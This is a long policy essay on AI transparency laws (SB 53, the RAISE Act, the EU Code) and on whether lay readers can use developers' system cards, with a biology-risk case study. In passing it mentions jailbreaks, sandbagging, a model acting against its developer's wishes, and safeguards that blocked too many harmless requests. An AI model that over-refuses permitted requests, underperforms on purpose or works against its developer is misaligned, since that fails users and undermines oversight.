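Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data. It prompted a 2026 paper by Shen, Liu and colleagues, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies*, which identified three gaps that can make such a law ineffective. One co-author, Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the expert report that shaped SB 53, so the criticism comes from people who generally favour transparency.

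They call the mismatch between a law's goals and the information it requires the "specification gap". For example, someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their name and likeness would need a way to search the training data, but AB 2013 only requires the developer to state whether the data includes any personal information. SB 53 has the same problem. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, a voter would want to know how bad the harm could be, how likely the company thinks it is, and what the company would do if its safeguards failed. A developer can summarise its assessments and their results without answering all of these questions.

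The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Advocates of AI transparency often cite food labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues show how poorly American regulators have policed them. In random samples from 1994, 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later abandoned the practice of random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and California would probably have to rely on a general competition law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

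SB 53 is much stronger here, with a named enforcer and far larger penalties. But checking whether a published result is true may be even harder than checking a food label. A laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure the vitamins, but the version of a model that a developer tested without safeguards isn't for sale.

The third gap, the "impact gap", is the most relevant to public understanding. Even accurate, well-enforced disclosure may change nothing because readers can't absorb the information or can't act on it. The researchers cite American home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do little to stop predatory lending. Companies may also report too much, because they are less likely to be penalized for that than for reporting too little. After food producers had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products listed it. An AI developer could similarly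 protect itself by attaching the same grave warning to every model, which would leave readers unable to tell which model deserved their attention.

A customer who dislikes how one company collects data can at least look for another, although Shen and colleagues doubt this choice is worth much when most companies train on as much of the internet as they can. But changing products offers no protection against a catastrophe, because a virus made with a model's help would also infect people who had never used the model. Public pressure over catastrophic risk would have to come mostly through politics, so it matters more that voters understand the risk than that customers do.

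They advise giving up on informing the average consumer directly, because a complete account of the data would overwhelm people. Instead, they want laws to help journalists, academics and non-profits turn disclosures into information consumers can act on. They also recommend a clear objective, a common format and a single website where all the companies file. SB 53 has none of these practical aids, and the institutional defence of the law would be more convincing if it did.

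### Does mandated disclosure ever inform people?

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In their article "The Failure of Mandated Disclosure" (2011) and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that requiring one party to give another information to improve the second party's decisions routinely fails. Legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and ordinary people have to read, understand and use it. Failure at any of these steps defeats the purpose.

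Ben-Shahar and Schneider put much of the blame on quantity. A single document may contain more than anyone can take in, and people face so many disclosures, from medical consent forms to terms of service, that they couldn't study them all even if each were reasonable by itself. They think most people sensibly don't try. They also doubt that simpler wording would solve the problem, because complicated matters are hard to simplify and a short form is still one of many. Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure anyway, they argue, because it looks like action, costs the government little and offends few people.

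That description fits SB 53 fairly well, since the legislature turned to disclosure only after Newsom had vetoed stricter rules. A person reading a system card also has even less reason to keep reading than a borrower with a mortgage form, because the borrower has to decide whether to sign.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing mainly about disclosures meant to improve an individual's choices. A safety framework can restrain a company even if only its rivals and a watchdog group read it, so their argument doesn't defeat the laws altogether. But if they are right, the usual remedy of adding a plain two-page summary to every system card would help fewer people than its supporters expect. Experiments on what readers understand could partly show how much it would help.

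### Disclosure in place of safety rules

Some critics consider the quality of disclosure secondary. They object that the laws require companies to describe how they manage a danger but not to keep it below any particular level.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 on ten principles using a four-level scale. It rates three principles, including transparency, as "partial", five as "vague", and two, data stewardship and explainability, as absent. On transparency, it credits the act with a large volume of disclosure but finds no provision for checking that readers understand it. On safety, it objects that the act never forbids a company to release a model. It concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

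The conclusion is slightly overstated, because large developers must also summarise the results of their assessments. The scores also depend on the analysis's own list of principles, and a law about catastrophic risk can reasonably leave data quality to other laws. But the point about safety is hard to dispute. Moses similarly observes that no California law sets a standard that frontier models must meet before release, and argues that companies' reports on their own risks tend to underestimate the threats.

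California's legislature came close to conceding the point. It wrote in finding (p) that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care, but the act doesn't require due care. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the gaps to technology industry lobbying, which he says led lawmakers to trade away safety and liability provisions.

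California's new audit laws don't yet fill the gap, since audits remain voluntary. A company audited under SB 813 can cite the audit in court if someone sues over harm from its AI, but under the law the audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. AB 1405's registry of auditors doesn't start until 2029, according to Moses.

A law can contain both disclosure and safety rules, as the first RAISE bill did before Governor Hochul negotiated away its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Supporters of the current laws can also say that disclosure was all that two governors would accept, and that the evidence it produces may help to win stricter rules later. Critics worry that disclosure may instead make stricter rules seem less urgent. Shen and colleagues cite research on "transparency-washing", in which publishing information makes a company appear to have reformed when it hasn't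 changed what it does.

The lack of safety rules also makes public understanding more important. In Europe, a regulator decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, so the leaflet in the packet only has to help the patient use it properly. No regulator makes that decision about a frontier model in California. Members of the public who want to know whether the developer should have released the model have to judge from the developer's own account, with no assurance that they will be able to understand it.

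## Whether the absence of a plain-language duty settles the matter

None of the publication clauses in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Code requires developers to write in language an ordinary reader can follow. One could infer that the drafters weren't aiming at public understanding, since lawmakers who want a document to be understood usually say so in the text. The strength of that inference depends on how other laws handle this, whether the wording of these three can be read more broadly, and what their drafters removed during drafting.

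### Laws that do require plain wording

Article 12(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to tell people how they use their personal data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". European data protection authorities ask whether an average member of the intended audience would understand a notice, and they suggest testing it on a panel of users. They have also fined companies over notices that anyone could open online. In 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million, partly because users needed up to five or six steps to reach some of the information and then found it vague. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined TikTok €750,000 for giving Dutch children a privacy statement in English.

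The AI Act itself contains a similar duty for a different reader. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to come with instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", meaning the organisations that use them. Providers must show that a system meets this requirement before selling it, and national authorities can check afterwards. This duty doesn't apply yet, so no authority has had to decide what counts as comprehensible. For general-purpose models, Article 53 requires providers to give businesses that build on them enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. So the EU's legislators did require comprehensible information about the models the Code covers, but for business customers.

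The closest match to a risk summary comes from US securities law. Since 1998, Rule 421(d) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to use plain English in the cover pages, summary and risk factors section of a prospectus, the document that offers securities to investors. The rule lists six writing principles, including short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. SEC staff comment on drafts, and the Commission can refuse to speed up an offering if the company made no real effort to comply. If a frontier developer sold shares to the public, it would have to explain in plain English how a disaster involving its models could cost investors money, but it could use technical language in its system card to explain how the same disaster could kill people.

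SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require plainness once, in the "short and plain statement" that every report of a critical safety incident must include. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT, whose officials must review them and so will notice if a statement is impossible to follow. A developer that fails to report an incident as the law requires can be fined. But the phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the drafters probably borrowed it from the federal rules of civil procedure to keep reports brief, without thinking much about lay readers. Under those rules, a lawsuit begins with "a short and plain statement of the claim", which should let the other side and the judge tell what the case is about.

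In each of these laws, the drafters knew who the reader was and made an official responsible for objecting to a bad document. The state publication clauses specify no reader, which suggests an innocent reason for the lack of a plain-language duty. A legislature can't easily require a document to be understandable to its readers if it hasn't decided who they are.

California's lawmakers did have precedents for a plain-language duty, though. Under the state's financial privacy law, a bank that designs its own privacy form must ensure that the form scores at least 50 on the Flesch reading-ease test, which is based on word and sentence length. In the 1970s, New York passed the first state law requiring plain language in consumer contracts. The closest precedent is SB 942, which California enacted in 2024 and which sits in the chapter immediately before SB 53's. It requires AI companies to offer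 a label for AI-generated images, video and audio that is clear, conspicuous and "understandable to a reasonable person". When the legislature passed SB 53 a year later, it included the first two requirements but not the third.

### What "clearly and conspicuously" covers

A defender of the wider reading could reply that "clearly" already covers how a document is worded. SB 53 doesn't define the term, and other California law offers support for both readings.

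California's law on automatically renewing subscriptions defines "clear and conspicuous" text by how it looks. The text must be in larger type, in contrasting type or colour, or set apart by marks that draw attention to it. For audio, the law requires only a volume and pace that make the words "readily audible and understandable". The state's online privacy law, which is in the same division of the code as SB 53, requires websites to "conspicuously post" a privacy policy, and defines this by where the link appears and how noticeable it is.

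Courts have sometimes read "clear and conspicuous" more generously, as requiring that people can understand a disclosure. In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), a federal appeals court considered a form telling job applicants that an employer might run a background check, a disclosure that federal law and a California statute both required to be clear and conspicuous. The court held that "clear" means reasonably understandable and "conspicuous" means readily noticeable. It found the form conspicuous but not clear, because its muddled wording would confuse a reasonable person. Federal rules on banks' privacy notices define the phrase in much the same way.

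*Gilberg* is the best authority for a readability duty in SB 53, but its support is limited. State courts needn't follow a federal court on the meaning of a California statute. The laws in that case required a clear disclosure, while SB 53 describes how a developer must publish. A court that did adopt "reasonably understandable" would still have to decide who must be able to understand. In *Gilberg* it was the job applicant. A frontier developer would answer that its framework is a technical document for technical readers, and nothing in the clause contradicts that.

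SB 942 makes the wider reading even harder to defend. Courts generally assume that each word in a statute adds something. If "clear" already meant understandable, the legislature had no reason to add "understandable to a reasonable person" to the label requirement. The phrase in SB 53 therefore gives the attorney general an arguable case against a framework that nobody outside the company could understand, but probably not against one that specialists can read.

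### Summaries and liberal construction

The transparency report must contain summaries. Summaries save readers effort, so this requirement is some evidence that legislators had in mind people who wouldn't read the full assessments.

A summary requirement isn't evidence that a law is meant for lay readers, because specialists use summaries too. Under the EU's 2014 regulation on clinical trials, a trial's sponsor must submit a summary of the results and a separate one "understandable to laypersons". EU lawmakers evidently thought an ordinary summary wouldn't serve lay readers. In California, the idea of a summary came from companies that wanted to disclose less, as the drafting history shows.

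The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally, which New York's act lacks, could justify giving "clearly" its wider meaning. But a company facing a fine could fairly complain that nobody had told it what reading level to write for.

### Who could make rules about form

The California Legislature did not leave plain-language requirements for an agency to write, as legislatures can. The final text of its *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. By contrast, the state's consumer privacy law directs regulators to make rules so that notices can be "easily understood by the average consumer", and the resulting regulations require businesses to avoid technical and legal jargon.

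By contrast, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that became the final RAISE Act, gives DIGIT express control over the form of one document, the disclosure statement about ownership and contacts that each large developer must file. Its wording on published documents is looser. DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency.

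A developer could make two arguments against a readability rule. The first is that the legislature knew how to grant power over form and did so only for the disclosure statement. The second is that the power to "consider" a requirement does not include the power to impose it. The second argument is weak, because there would be little point in letting an office consider requirements it could never adopt. The first has some force against a rule that frameworks themselves must reach a certain reading level, because DIGIT would have to base that rule on its own interpretation of "clearly", but it has little force against a rule requiring an extra summary for general readers.

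New York's courts do enforce this kind of limit on agencies. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had settled a policy question that belonged to the legislature. DIGIT would have a stronger case, since the legislature has explicitly given it responsibility for publication requirements.

The absence of a plain-language duty is weaker evidence of the law's aim in New York than in California, because New York's legislature left the question open and created an office that can decide it. However, the standard it gave the office is "safety and transparency", which doesn't mention public understanding. In Europe, the AI Office already controls the form of one public document, the summary of a model's training content, for which providers must use its template. There is no template for the risk summaries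 in the Code's Measure 10.2.

### What California's lawmakers cut

The Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, before the bill contained any duty to publish. Wiener added the publication duties in July, and they took their final form in the Assembly by early September. The table compares the two stages. The July column includes amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which Wiener accepted.

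| Subject | July 2025 version | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes its topics "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" them |
| Risk assessments of a new model | The results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Decision to release the model | The reasoning, how the company decided, and the limits of its assessments | Not required |
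| Outside testers | How much time and access they had, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could disclose | A summary of the extent of their involvement |
| Repeating the company's tests | How far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | Not required |
| Shutting a model down | Whether the developer can do so promptly | Not required |
| Risks from in-house use | Assessments published on the company's website | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
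| Unclear wording in the framework | A yearly auditor's report, from 2030, on passages too unclear to check | Not required |
| Basic facts about the model | Not required | Seven items, from every frontier developer |

Both specialists and ordinary readers lost information through these changes. Evaluators can no longer count on learning whether a company restricted what its outside testers could say, and voters can no longer count on learning why the company thought the model fit to release or whether it could switch the model off. The last two facts take hardly any technical knowledge to understand, so they were some of the most useful in the bill for general readers.

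The rule on unclear wording came closest to a duty of clarity, but it was for auditors, who would have asked whether a framework was "stated clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied". A framework full of precise jargon could pass that test.

Business groups fairly clearly wanted the cuts. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked lawmakers to drop the new transparency report and let companies rely on their existing model cards, adding "only a high-level summary of evaluations" and a note of any outside testing. The final act comes close to that proposal. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the same groups welcomed the move to summaries in September but still objected to other parts of the bill. The Assembly committee had warned that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth" and could give a false impression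 that some models were safer than others, but lawmakers then allowed a company's card to serve as its report.

The trade groups objected to detail mainly on security grounds. They wrote that publishing precise cybersecurity practices was almost like a bank posting the location of its cameras and the routines of its guards. They quoted the governor's expert group, which had advised caution with specific vulnerabilities but thought companies could safely publish general information about risks. Security is a fair reason to leave things out, and some of what lawmakers removed could have helped an attacker. But it doesn't justify avoiding plain wording, because a company can explain in everyday language what sort of harm a model makes easier without revealing how it guards the weights. The trade groups' letters complained about detail, cost and penalties, but not about a plain-language duty,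 since no version had included one.

SB 53's lack of a plain-language duty is weaker evidence of the legislature's intent than a deletion would be. California courts treat the deletion of a provision from a bill as strong evidence that the final act doesn't contain it, so a court would be unlikely to read the deleted phrase "in specific detail" back into SB 53. But neither the July text nor the September text had a plain-language clause to delete, and as far as the record shows, nobody proposed one for the legislature to reject.

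### What the committees expected readers to do

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was clearer about the intended readers than the bill is. In July it wrote that the transparency report would be one that "lawmakers and outside experts can use" to spot imminent risks and judge a company's precautions, which is almost exactly the evidence view.

The committee had broader hopes for publishing assessments of in-house use, which it wrote would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public to better understand and prepare for potential risks". This is the clearest link in the bill's history between a particular duty and public understanding, but these assessments are the only documents that lawmakers later made confidential. The committee also lowered its expectations of the whole bill between July, when it promised "insight and scrutiny" into how companies develop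 their models, and September, when it promised "some insight and scrutiny".

The bill's sponsors also spoke of informing people. In a letter that the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) reproduced, Secure AI Project and its allies complained that companies were managing these risks without any requirement to "inform the public about their risk management practices". But the remedy they described was for companies to write, publish and follow safety protocols. They seem to have equated publishing with informing, the assumption O'Neill criticised.

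Lawmakers strengthened the language about public awareness in the bill's opening findings while removing from its duties much of what might have produced that awareness. The July findings referred to an "information asymmetry" between people with privileged access to data and "the broader public". The final findings dropped that phrase and added a hope for "increased awareness" of what frontier models can do. The new wording may have been meant to compensate for the cuts, or different people may have negotiated the two parts without anyone comparing them.

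### New York and the Code

In New York, the governor requested the changes. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to "conspicuously publish" their safety protocols, so the word "clearly" entered the law with the rest of California's language. The June bill also let state officials see the protocols on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The final act doesn't give officials this access, though DIGIT could require developers to send it their frameworks.

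In her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul wrote that developers would have to publish frameworks "with standardized criteria to promote transparency". Standard criteria help readers compare companies, and most readers who would do so are regulators, researchers and rivals. The final act standardises little beyond its ten headings, so it falls short even of the standardisation she described.

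Although the text shrank on some points, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers kept several important provisions of their own bill. The June version required a detailed description of how a developer tests its models, and the final act extends "in detail" to all ten topics. New York's negotiators therefore kept, and in one way expanded, a requirement that California's negotiators had just given up.

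It is harder to say who was behind the governor's requests. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, presented its signing as a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms." A sponsor has reason to emphasize the opposition he overcame, and the release doesn't connect the lobbying to any particular change. Hochul could also have wanted the two states' rules to match regardless of any lobbying.

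The final Code dropped an explicit reference to public understanding. Its third draft, published in March 2025, had a separate commitment on public transparency, under which signatories would publish information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risks. In the final version, publication shares a commitment with record-keeping, and signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports. The change still bears on whether the Code aims at public understanding, but it matters less than it may seem. The draft already limited the duty to cases where publication was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so even there public understanding was a means of reducing risk.

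Nobody has shown who asked for the change. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that the companies building the models had separate workshops with the drafters. Those workshops gave the companies an opportunity to press for the change, but they don't show that the companies did so.

### Which view the history favours

California's drafting history favours the record view only moderately. The duty to comply with the published framework was the only major publication duty that became firmer between July and September. But lawmakers also weakened the record by dropping the audits and cutting the maximum fine, so accountability can't have been their top priority. The evidence view explains why the committee had experts in mind in July and why officials still receive reports on in-house use. It doesn't easily explain why lawmakers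 then removed so much that experts would have wanted.

The changes to the duties give the least support to the view that the laws promise an informed public. But they don't refute it, because lawmakers may accept a weaker bill to get it signed without changing their minds about what they want. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, and the legislature kept its stated hope of alerting the public.

The history supports firmer conclusions about Europe than about New York. The Code's drafters kept a demanding report for the AI Office but cut back what they had written about public understanding, which fits the evidence view well. New York's insistence on detail is consistent with seeking either an enforceable record or expert scrutiny, and the negotiations give little reason to favor one explanation over the other.

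## Whether readers can use what has been published so far

Developers have been publishing under SB 53 for eleven months, so it is possible to check who can use the documents, whatever legislators intended. Whether a particular reader can use them depends heavily on where in a very long document the developer has put the facts that reader needs.

### What developers have published

Many large developers already had a safety framework when the law took effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Several have since revised theirs. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code.

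SB 53 lets a system card serve as the transparency report, and Anthropic and OpenAI have kept publishing these cards. They released at least ten between February and November 2026, counting one addendum. The cards are long. Anthropic's June card is 319 pages, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and its September card is more than 200.

The relevant pages can be harder to find than to read. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, the chapter on the gravest risks starts on page 71, after chapters on topics such as health advice and factual errors. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI moved this material to the front of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Stephen Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, found the biology results on pages 7 to 22. OpenAI also published that card as web pages with a heading for each topic,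 which makes it easier to search. SB 53 didn't require either improvement, and OpenAI could reverse both in its next card.

The seven basic facts that SB 53 requires are as thin in practice as they looked in the statute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers most of them in a few lines on pages 11 and 12. Readers learn there that the model produces only text and is multilingual, but not which languages it supports. They have to follow a link to another document to find out which uses Anthropic prohibits.

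Anthropic doesn't label this card as a transparency report under SB 53 or as a public summary under the Code. It mentions the two sets of rules once, in the introduction, to explain what the Frontier Compliance Framework is for. Readers therefore can't tell which statements Anthropic had to make. The full Model Reports go to the AI Office rather than the public, so Europeans can read much the same material as Californians.

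OpenAI starts with a "Safety Overview" and Anthropic with a four-page executive summary. Neither company labels its overview as a version for general readers. Anthropic's uses terms such as "prompt injection" and "sandbagging" without explaining them, so it is closer to a short card for people who would read the long one.

### A lay reader's question about biological weapons

Suppose a reader with no technical training has heard that AI could help terrorists make a virus. The reader wants to know how much Anthropic's model could help and what the company has done about it.

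Readers will most likely start with the launch announcement. Anthropic replaced version 5.1 with 5.2 in November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Readers learn from this that safeguards exist, but not how much help the model could give without them. They need the card for that, and the September card gives the answer on page 2 in one 50-word sentence.

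According to that sentence, the model has "CB-1 capabilities", which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not reach "CB-2", the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This answers the question, and Anthropic explains both labels in the same place. It is much better than a risk summary on page 212, which would have satisfied SB 53.

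The sentence also shows why a simple readability rule might not help much. It scores about zero on the Flesch test, far below the 50 that California expects of banks' privacy forms, though a single sentence is an unfair sample. Yet it is one of the card's more informative sentences for a lay reader.

The answer becomes less definite further into the document. On page 2 Anthropic judges that the model *has* CB-1 capabilities. On page 15 it writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. On page 23 it writes that the test results support the view that the model "may cross" the threshold. A specialist will recognise that Anthropic is taking precautions before it is certain, but a lay reader could reasonably wonder whether the model can help make a weapon or Anthropic is only being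 careful.

The account of what Anthropic has done is on page 15. It lists five kinds of protection, and the reader has to know, or look up, what most of them are:

| Anthropic's term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Real-time classifier guards | Programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones |
| Access controls for guard exemptions | Limits on who may use the model with some of the screening switched off |
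| Bug bounty program and threat intelligence | Payments to outsiders who report flaws, and research into what attackers are doing |
| Rapid-response options for jailbreaks | Ways to react quickly when someone finds a trick that defeats the safeguards |
| Security controls against model weight theft | Measures to stop anyone stealing the model itself |

Even a reader who looks up every term can't tell how well these protections work. The table of contents lists seven pages on the coverage and robustness of the cyber safeguards but has no such heading for the biological ones. On page 3, in a paragraph about hacking, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A hurried reader might take this as reassurance about biology.

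It is also unclear which safeguards Anthropic means when it writes on page 2 that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards it "deployed with Claude Fable 5". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Anthropic still barred work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The change may have been sensible, but the sentence on page 2 could refer to the safeguards before or after it, and only readers who had followed the news would know there was a difference.

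The description of Mythos is also confusing. According to pages 2 and 11, it has looser safeguards than Fable and is for vetted users only, but according to page 12, it "has no safeguards".

Anthropic concludes that its protections make the risk of catastrophe in this category "low, but still not negligible". To learn why, the reader has to open a second document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, whose public version is redacted. More than 65 pages of that report cover the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes. The contents list also shows that Anthropic had updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so anyone comparing the September card with earlier ones has to check whether "CB-2" still means the same thing.

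Anthropic defines CB-1 and CB-2 under both the older Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. Probably only the Frontier Compliance Framework is legally binding, but readers cannot tell this from the definitions.

After an hour or two, a persistent lay reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic thinks its model might help a science graduate make a known weapon, blocks most people from using it that way, and considers the remaining danger low. The reader couldn't say how often the blocks fail, how likely an attack is, or what "low" means in numbers. They also couldn't learn from the biology pages what result would have made Anthropic withhold the model.

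A reader who goes on to the evidence, on pages 17 to 33, may come away more alarmed than the results justify. Anthropic sets "benchmarks of notable capability" for its automated tests, and the model beat several of them. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable, and 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. A chart with a bar rising above a dashed line can make a benchmark look like a safety limit that the model has broken, but these benchmarks aren't safety limits, and beating them doesn't by itself trigger CB-2.

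### The same card for a journalist

A journalist on a deadline can get an accurate sentence from page 2 and ask the company or a biologist about the rest, but may be tempted to report only the rating because it is short and official. The day after OpenAI released GPT-6.2, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), a one-minute article, reported that the card rated both versions "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical" for cybersecurity. This was correct, but a newspaper reader who hasn't read OpenAI's framework could take "High" to mean a high chance of an attack, when it describes what the model can do.

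Journalists also favour stories about change. In the September card, Anthropic kept the same rating and safeguards for biology, but raised its assessment of the danger from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", which is more newsworthy. People who learn about risk from the news will hear when a company changes its assessment, but may hear nothing about a serious risk that stays the same for a year.

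### The same card for a biosecurity researcher

A biosecurity researcher can do far more with pages 17 to 33. For example, they can see that Anthropic updated its virology image test and reported scores from both versions. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. This suggests that small gaps between models on this test mean little, and Anthropic agrees.

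The researcher can also question the conclusion. Anthropic decided that the model doesn't reach CB-2 mainly because experts who worked with it noticed weaknesses, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. One exercise seems to be evidence against that conclusion. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. If the model lets generalists nearly match specialists, it may be closer to replacing scarce expertise than the overall finding suggests.

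Anthropic can respond that the specialists still caught technical problems the model missed, that five teams are too few to settle much, and that the teams were defending a crop, which is a different task from building a weapon. Anthropic describes the exercise in enough detail for a researcher to judge how much weight it deserves.

Anthropic also discloses a flaw in its own evidence. Most of the exercises with human experts used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. If so, the experts may have underestimated what the final model can do, and Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly lowers its confidence. A lay reader probably wouldn't see why this admission matters.

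Outsiders can't repeat two of the tests because they use unpublished genetic sequences, a choice made so that the model can't have seen the answers in training. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards for details of several other tests. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for one of ten viruses, but Anthropic doubts that success on this test shows that a design would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop the test.

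Outside specialists have already used the card this way. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, expand the exercises with human experts and commission independent risk assessments. As the evidence view predicts, a few qualified readers found enough in the card to criticise the company's judgement, although they had to rely on Anthropic for every result.

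### Comparing one developer with another

A reader might also want to know whether Anthropic's model is more dangerous than OpenAI's. Anthropic uses "CB-1" and "CB-2", while OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical". In OpenAI's 2025 framework, "High" in biology meant meaningfully helping novices create known threats, which is close to CB-1. So the companies have reached similar findings about their best models, but readers have to compare the two frameworks to discover this.

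Anthropic's cards don't always use the same terms either. In the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic wrote, with some uncertainty, that the model would give "limited" help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. A reader would have to work out how that relates to the CB-1 judgement on Mythos 5.1.

The tests overlap a little. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a biology model, lists in its contents a test of whether altered virus shells will assemble correctly, and Anthropic used a test with the same name in September. Readers still need to check the test conditions before comparing scores, because Anthropic ran its test in five versions, with different tools and training data, and the scores depended on the version.

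Developers also keep introducing new tests. Turner found several in the GPT-6.2 card he hadn't seen before. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Developers need new tests because models soon do too well on the old ones, but each new test makes it harder to compare a model with its predecessors.

Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Blueprints of Trust* that the lack of a standard structure for system cards will confuse organisations trying to choose between products. They work for Red Hat, a software company, so they have business customers in mind. They want developers to make more of the content machine-readable, which would help a company's risk department but do little for voters. They also describe 22 system cards that Meta published for general users on how Facebook and Instagram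 rank what people see, so large developers can evidently write for the public when they want to.

No published study appears to have measured how readable the safety frameworks are, though researchers have compared their content. In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria concern how well a company plans to manage risk, so a framework could score highly and still be impossible for a voter to follow.

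### What experiments have shown about lay readers

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers designed a one-page card on the benefits and risks of an AI system and tested it against a fuller report with the same kind of content. The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts and a sample of the US public matched to the population by age, sex and race.

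The participants read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Each participant got the card for one system and the report for the other, and after reading each document wrote an email supporting or opposing the system it described. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. An email scored well if it made a clear recommendation and backed it with specific arguments.

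| Group | Email rating with report | Email rating with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (65) | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts (65) | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| General public (105) | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public who used the card wrote better emails than developers who used the report. This is good evidence that a disclosure's form affects how well people can use it, and that even readers who know the subject can struggle with a long document. It also counts against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubts about simpler disclosures, at least for people who have agreed to read one.

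Even with the card, the public's emails scored slightly below the middle of the scale on average. The card also widened the gap between the public and the developers and compliance experts, because it helped the experts and developers more. The researchers had already worked hard on the wording. Their first version used short phrases without technical terms, and its reading level suited 16- and 17-year-olds.

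The experiment is weaker evidence about system cards. Most people can imagine what might go wrong if a supermarket checkout stored their face, but few can picture the steps in making a virus. The participants were also paid to read, and someone can write a good email by repeating a risk from the card without understanding it. The report that the card outperformed was also far shorter than 200 pages, since people read it and wrote an email in under ten minutes on average.

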